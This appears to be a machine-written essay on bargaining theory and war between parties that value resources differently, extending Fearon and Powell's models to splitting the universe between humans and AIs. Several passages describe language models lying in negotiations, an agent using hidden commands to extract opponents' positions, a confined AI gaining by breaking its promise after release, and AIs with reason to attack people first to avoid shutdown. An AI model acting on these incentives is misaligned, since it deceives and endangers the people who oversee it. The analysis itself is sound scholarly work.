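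With the same points, such a bluff can shrink the total. Suppose the countries can divide each issue and each gets points in proportion to its share. If both are honest, A can take irrigation and seasonal flexibility and B can take the rest, for 7 points each. If A instead pretends to want hydropower and "concedes" it in return for monitoring and half the fishing rights, A gets 8.5 points and B gets 5, no more than B would get from half of everything. The total falls from 14 to 13.5 because half the fishing rights go to the country that values them less.

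The bluff can also leave A worse off than telling the truth. If B believes A and offers to share both hydropower and irrigation equally, with the other issues divided as before, A gets 5 points and B gets 6.

Two negotiators who both lie about their preferences can do worse than if they had never negotiated. Suppose each sibling in the earlier example claims the other's weights, so the farmer pretends to want the coal land and the factory owner pretends to want the arable land. Adjusted winner then gives each of them mostly the parcel they value less, and each share is worth 0.27 of the whole estate by its owner's true weights. Each would have received 0.73 by being honest, or 0.5 on average from a coin flip for everything. According to Pacific Standard, Brams argues that a side can manipulate the procedure successfully only if it knows precisely how the other will distribute its points.

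The experiments suggest that lying helps the liar, but only slightly. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge how often other models lied, and found rates from about 11 percent for Grok 4 to 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In multi-issue negotiations, a model that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent won about 2 percentage points more of the joint gain. Several models lied much more when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Li and colleagues found that agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6 percent of the joint value, compared with 19.5 percent for agents told to be honest, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss in their study therefore came from poor understanding rather than deception.

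A language model may not be able to keep its bargaining position secret anyway. The agent that won the most value for itself in the MIT-led competition used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. The overall winner prepared by analysing both sides' priorities and included safeguards against this kind of attack.

One remedy is to wait until the parties have a deal. In 1985, the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed that a neutral third party could then interview each side in confidence and suggest an improvement, which would replace the original deal only if both accepted. Once the price is settled, the buyer can admit to the deadline more safely. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended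 that location, compared with 94 percent of the winners afterwards.

Earlier attempts to put Raiffa's idea into practice had little success. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs had reached inefficient deals and only 21 improved them. In their own experiment, pairs of strangers negotiated the sale of a web domain, and a language model then interviewed each person and drafted a new agreement. Both sides accepted it in 65 of 75 pairs. The price almost never changed, and the new terms mostly covered matters such as payment, timing and help with the transfer. People who had this help were more satisfied than those who didn't, though part of the difference may reflect the extra attention. The stakes were small, with a bonus of at most $3, and participants were told that they were not competing for it.

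Parties dividing resources could try something similar by agreeing that each will get half of everything, then letting a mediator look for swaps. Neither could end up worse off than with its half. But they would still have to agree on an exchange rate. In the siblings' original estate, the farmer would give up as much as 4 units of coal land for 1 unit of arable land. If the farmer admits this, the factory owner can demand nearly that much, so the farmer still has a reason to understate how much the arable land is worth.

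## Would the parties still fight, and would the division last?

Even if two parties find a division that suits both, they may fight for everything instead, or one may accept its share and attack later. Political scientists have studied both dangers in wars between states. Most of their models assume the two sides want the same things, and the results change when they don't.

### Why states fight costly wars

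*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys resources the two sides could have kept. In its example, two states can either split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for it with an even chance of winning. Fighting leaves each state with $30 on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. Fearon asks what could stop rational states from agreeing on such a split, and finds two convincing answers.

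One reason states may still fight is private information about strength or determination. If both states are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Rational states with the same evidence would agree about the odds. But a state whose army is better than it looks may be unable to prove it, because a weak state would make the same claim, and revealing a plan to win would help the enemy prepare.

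Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about the two armies than Russia did, but couldn't reveal what it knew without weakening its position. Russia saw no need to make real concessions over Korea or Manchuria.

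The other answer is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one will later have reason to break it. Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but found it less persuasive. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem too. Two states that want the same holy site could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, but the loser might fight anyway. Powell is replying partly to scholars such as Monica Toft, who explains ethnic violence by the indivisibility of territory.

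### How confident can both sides be?

If fighting destroys nothing, a side that puts its chance of winning at 70 percent will accept only a deal that gives it at least 70 percent of its maximum. If both sides also weight the resources identically, no deal can satisfy them both when the chances they give themselves add up to more than 100 percent, as when each thinks it has a 51 percent chance of winning.

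When the parties weight resources differently, they can be much more overconfident and still prefer to divide them. In the 100-to-1 example, each side gets 99 percent of its maximum by taking the kind of resource it prefers, so it would reject the split only if it put its chance of winning above 99 percent. Both sides could be 98 percent sure of victory and still prefer the split. With opposite preferences of 10 to 1, the threshold is 91 percent, and at 3 to 1 it is 75 percent. In Fearon's example, if the two states had opposite preferences stronger than 4 to 1, each would get more than $80 worth of the prize, so they could make peace even if each was sure of winning.

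A side that is more than 99 percent confident of winning might still accept a better offer, such as the earlier one that gave a stronger galaxy side about half of the near resources as well. The Earth side would agree if it thought its chance of winning was below 50 percent.

Peace is also easier to reach because fighting destroys resources. In the 100-to-1 example, even a side certain to win would prefer the split if the war would destroy more than about 1 percent of everything. With identical weights, the war would have to destroy more than half.

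This depends on the sides preferring different things. If both prefer near resources to distant ones, one by 100 to 1 and the other by 10 to 1, no deal can satisfy both once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.08. Russia and Japan were disputing two territories, so they might in principle have taken one each. But if Russia was 99 percent sure of winning both, it would have given one up only if that territory made up less than 1 percent of their combined value to Russia.

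Different weights also discourage bluffing. Powell describes the trade-off facing a state that doesn't know how much its opponent will accept. A tougher demand brings more if it succeeds but is more likely to start a war. Suppose the odds in a fight are even and the galaxy side, which already expects all the far resources, considers demanding half of the near ones too. Success would raise its expected value from 99 percent to about 99.5, while a war would cut it to 50. The demand is worth making only if it has less than about a 1 percent chance of causing a war. With identical weights and no war damage, a side that expects half of everything loses nothing by demanding more, because fighting is also worth half.

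### Attacking after the division

The 99 percent threshold also applies after the parties have divided the resources. A side that holds 99 percent of its maximum can gain only the last 1 percent by seizing everything. If it would lose all it has in a failed attack, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. A smaller chance is enough if it would lose less.

| Share of its holdings the attacker loses if it fails | Chance of success needed with identical weights | Chance needed with 100-to-1 weights |
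|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

The division protects better against open war than against sabotage that the attacker could deny. An attempt to seize everything might be worth making even if it would probably fail, as long as the attacker would lose little by trying.

The parties may also fear a surprise attack. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters help in many other games, but not in this one, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

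With identical weights and no war damage, any advantage from striking first can break the peace, since the two sides' chances of winning by surprise add up to more than 100 percent. With 100-to-1 weights, neither side would want to launch a surprise attack with a 95 percent chance of success if failure meant losing everything. But fear could still lead them to attack, because either side would do better to strike first if it thought the other was more than about 4 percent likely to launch such an attack.

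Fearon thinks two states could probably resolve this fear by talking if neither wanted to attack an opponent that stayed peaceful. He notes that European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated the value of striking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more plausibly worsen other causes of war. Two parties with new and untested weapons would not have those years of peace to reassure them.

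### When power is about to shift

A side that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can. Fearon points out that it may do so because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Germany and Austria would have had no way to hold a stronger Russia to the promise.

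Powell shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. The side that is weak today has to promise future concessions to avoid an attack, but will have reason to break the promise once it becomes strong. War follows if the shift in power in one period is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, the amount left after each side gets what it could have got by fighting. If war destroys a tenth of everything and the states are very patient, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in their chances of winning will lead them to fight.

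Different weights increase the surplus. Suppose the Earth side's chance of winning is about to rise from 20 to 80 percent. With identical weights and little war damage, the galaxy side would rather fight now than see its share fall from 80 to 20 percent. With 100-to-1 weights, the galaxy side can satisfy the stronger Earth side with 81 percent of the near resources and still keep more than 99 percent of its own maximum.

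But this works only if the galaxy side can expect to keep its gain. In Fearon's model, once the rising state is strong, it dictates terms that its rival is only just willing to accept. Here the Earth side could take about 80 percent of the galaxies and leave the galaxy side with 20 percent of its maximum. The Earth side would gain less than 1 percent, but that would be enough reason to do it if nothing stopped it. If the galaxy side foresaw this, it might attack while it still had an 80 percent chance of winning. A modest penalty for reopening the deal would remove the Earth side's incentive to do so, and with it the galaxy side's reason to attack first.

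A race to build superintelligence could produce a more extreme shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. If the leading state will soon be certain to win a war without losses, it will have no reason to leave its rival even the resources it cares least about. A rival with an even chance of winning today might therefore prefer to fight now, however differently the two sides value the resources.

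Dividing resources can itself shift power if the resources have military uses. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns doubted Stalin would stop there, because the islands would give him an advantage he could use to demand more. Similarly, a side that takes nearly all the galaxies could eventually build far larger forces than the side that keeps Earth.

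Gradual transfers make this less dangerous. Powell recounts a later result by Fearon that states need not fight over strategic territory if each small transfer shifts their chances of winning only slightly. Each concession leads to further demands, but the side making concessions is never better off fighting. Settling distant galaxies would take a very long time, so it would shift power slowly. Handing over a launch site or an advanced factory in the solar system could shift it suddenly.

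So far each side has been a single actor, but Powell also considers leaders who face rivals at home. Suppose the leaders get 90 percent of their side's resources while in office and 10 percent if they lose office. They have only an even chance of staying in office under a peaceful 100-to-1 division in their side's favor, but would be sure to stay after winning a war. The leaders would gain from war if their chance of winning was above 55 percent, although their side as a whole should fight only if that chance was above 99 percent.

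### The handover date

A division by time has the additional weakness that the side that goes first has a reason to keep the resource when its turn ends. In the flow model with discount rates of 5 and 0.5 percent, the handover comes in year 36, and at the start each side expects 84 percent of its maximum. By year 36, the impatient side holds the resource and has nothing more to receive under the agreement. Its discount rate is still 5 percent, so it wants the next 36 years of income as much as it wanted the first 36.

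Each side would do better to fight for all the remaining income than to keep the agreement if its chance of winning were above its figure in the table. These figures are for a fight that destroys nothing.

| Years until the handover | Impatient side | Patient side |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 84% | 84% |
| 20 | 63% | 90% |
| 10 | 39% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At the handover, the impatient side gains by refusing to leave if it has any chance of success. The two thresholds then add up to 100 percent, as they do for parties with identical weights, because the impatient side has nothing more to gain from the agreement.

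The two sides could make the same deal again, with a new handover in year 72. If the odds in a fight were even, both would prefer this to fighting. But a patient side that foresaw such delays would be less willing to agree in the first place. To that side today, a handover in year 72 is worth 70 percent of its maximum, one in year 108 is worth 58 percent, and one in year 144 is worth 49 percent, which is less than it would expect from an even fight today.

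Under the concession discussed earlier, in which the impatient side kept a tenth of the income permanently, that side would gain by fighting only if its chance of winning was above 10 percent. The patient side could instead hold the resource from the start and pay the income to the impatient side for 36 years. Its temptation to stop paying would be greatest on the first day, when the payments it owed were worth 16 percent of its maximum, and would shrink every year. The impatient side would still have nothing to lose by attacking in year 36, but it would have to capture the resource rather than just refuse to hand it over.

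A division by place needs no such date. If the weights don't change, a side that gets 99 percent of its maximum from its own territory today will get the same from it in a million years. *Stratified Utopia* prefers a division by place because of how a handover would affect people on Earth. It also notes that governments have long experience with borders between places and little with borders between eras.

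The essay's objection to a handover would apply even if everyone kept the agreement, and the commitment problem strengthens the case for dividing by place. However, parties that differ only in patience can't simply switch to a division by place, because they agree about which places are valuable.

### Does a longer future help?

Game theorists often argue that caring about the future encourages cooperation, because players who will meet again can punish each other for cheating. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that caring about the future can also discourage cooperation. In their model, conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more highly, when resources can grow faster, when the parties start with more, and when conflict is more effective. Patient parties preparing to settle the universe would meet at least the first two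 conditions.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, explain how this can lead to open war. Suppose two rivals can't make a binding agreement to disarm, and a war would permanently weaken the loser. To stay at peace, both must keep paying for weapons, while victory might end that expense forever. The more a side cares about the future, the more it gains from ending it. Lawsuits can work the same way, since a company that keeps settling out of court may attract new claims, while winning in court may discourage them.

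In a laboratory test of the idea, participants could settle for a guaranteed payoff or gamble on a conflict, and the game had a fixed chance of continuing after each round. Participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. This doesn't contradict the standard result that repeated play can sustain cooperation, because that result assumes a cheated player can still retaliate.

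President Eisenhower considered a similar calculation in 1953. Powell quotes a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in which Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States might have to consider whether to start a war at the best available moment.

Different weights can make armed peace better than war. Suppose weapons cost each side a tenth of its income forever, a war would destroy a twentieth of everything, and victory would end the need for weapons. With identical weights and even odds, peace gives each side 45 percent of its maximum, and war gives it 47.5 percent on average. With 100-to-1 weights, peace gives each side 89 percent, and weapons would have to consume more than half of each side's income for war to be better.

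This advantage remains as the parties become more patient. A war that causes damage for only a few years matters little to a party that cares about the next billion years. But dividing resources by place brings a gain every year, so the total gain grows along with everything else the party cares about.

Patience is most dangerous when both sides also want the same place. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that many people in ethnic and religious conflicts value the future highly because they identify with their group's survival or hope for salvation. If two such groups claim the same city, there are no gains from dividing it to discourage them from fighting, and both may see the rewards of victory as lasting forever.

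Short horizons can keep the peace for a while. Edelstein, in *Over the Horizon* (2017), argues that leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats, hoping to benefit from cooperation in the meantime. In Edelstein's account, Britain in the 1920s concentrated on its immediate economic problems instead of the possible threat from Germany, and the two countries cooperated more than might have been expected. By 1939, according to Powell, British leaders had learned enough about Hitler's demands to conclude that they would rather fight than satisfy them. An impatient party might similarly let a patient one become much stronger, because the danger lies in years that the impatient party hardly values.

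### Enforcing the division

The expansion of the universe would eventually enforce much of a division by place. Settlers in seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could never send anything back to Earth, so they could never attack it, and in time Earth will be unable to reach them. Within the remaining eighth, safety depends on whether defence is easier than attack, which nobody knows. The division is probably most vulnerable before the first probes leave, when the two sides are still close together and either could seize everything.

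Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that great powers such as the United States and China should consider agreeing to share future resources before either knows which would otherwise dominate. A side that is sure of winning has a strong reason to refuse a deal or break one.

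In its example, two powers each have an even chance of total dominance, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each, while an even split would give each 5,000. After each side has received as much as the gamble is worth to it, 98 percent of the resources are left over. If one side's chance of winning rises to 99 percent, this surplus falls to 9 percent.

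That decline comes from diminishing returns. If two sides had linear value and 100-to-1 weights, the even-handed split would give them the same total gain at odds of 99 to 1 as at even odds. Their opportunity for a deal would disappear only as the stronger side's chance of winning rose from 99 to 100 percent. They could therefore wait longer, but they may not notice when they have waited too long.

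Forethought discusses several ways to enforce an early agreement. The two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win with a single betrayal and each could detect and punish small violations by the other. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons relied on similar monitoring, and one of them restricted missile defences so that both countries would remain vulnerable. But a power might secretly build what it needed to break away from the agreement.

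The parties could instead agree for 20 years at a time and then renegotiate. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But Forethought warns that both sides might race for a stronger position as the end of the agreement approached, causing it to break down. Even a division by place would then have much the same problem as one with a handover date.

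AI could make stronger commitments possible. Each power could give an AI system the authority to punish violations, even if its own leaders later wanted to stop it. The two could also build a joint military force, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce the treaty against either of them. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Much depends on whether each side can check what the other's system will do.

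Such a system could impose a smaller penalty if the sides had different weights. To deter a side that was certain of winning, it would have to destroy a little over 1 percent of the winner's resources in the 100-to-1 example, compared with more than half if the weights were identical. The system would still have to be able to impose the penalty after the other side had lost all its power.

A deal is especially hard to enforce when one side receives its benefit first. Suppose people have confined a powerful AI and offer to release it if it will leave them half of the universe. Once free, the AI can break its promise without undoing its release, and it gets twice as much by doing so. It benefits from being honest only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to cheat them. If they can't tell an honest AI from a good liar, and release it because they think it has a 50 percent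 chance of being honest, a liar gets more than an honest AI would.

An AI gives up less by being honest when the parties weight resources differently. Suppose people release every honest AI and every dishonest one they fail to detect, and the dishonest ones they catch get nothing. If honesty means giving up half of its maximum, an AI does better by being honest only if people would catch more than half of the dishonest ones. If it gives up only what it values least, worth 1 percent of its maximum, catching slightly more than 1 percent is enough.

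Even that may be too much to hope for if the AI understands its inspectors far better than they understand it. The threat to keep it confined also has little force if a competitor is about to release a similar AI. And people who could reliably read an AI's intentions might be able to build one that shared their goals, and then they would not need the bargain.

### Peace through continuing trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also doubt that humans and AIs could rely on a single promise not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so the two sides could make billions of small trades. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer.

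In one model, humans and AIs are two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Under current law, AI systems are property, so their owners can shut down or reprogram any that pursue unwanted goals. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have reason to do the same. Both sides would be better off at peace, but attacking is the best choice for each whatever the other does.

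Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful. Trade is different because an attack would end all future exchanges. If those exchanges are worth more to a side than what it could seize, that side does better by keeping the peace. In the 100-to-1 example, even a side certain of winning would not attack if continuing trade was worth more than about 1 percent of its maximum.

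Their argument is limited to AIs powerful enough to threaten people but not to defeat them reliably. They expect this range to be wide. Even if AIs became better than people at every task, people might still have a *comparative advantage* in some, meaning AIs would gain by leaving those tasks to people and concentrating on more valuable work.

But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people can be better than ignoring them. An AI might gain still more by seizing the land and energy that people use and doing the work itself. The future gains from trade also have to outweigh the savings that McBride and Skaperdas describe, since a party that eliminates its rival no longer has to spend resources guarding against it.

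A one-time division of the universe creates few continuing exchanges, and trade between galaxies would involve such long delays and interest costs that the two sides would lose little by ending it. Trade would work better in the years before the first probes leave, when the two sides could exchange computing power, equipment and access to launch sites in small instalments. Each side would then have a reason to keep the peace until the next delivery, but, as with a handover date, that reason would disappear after the last one.
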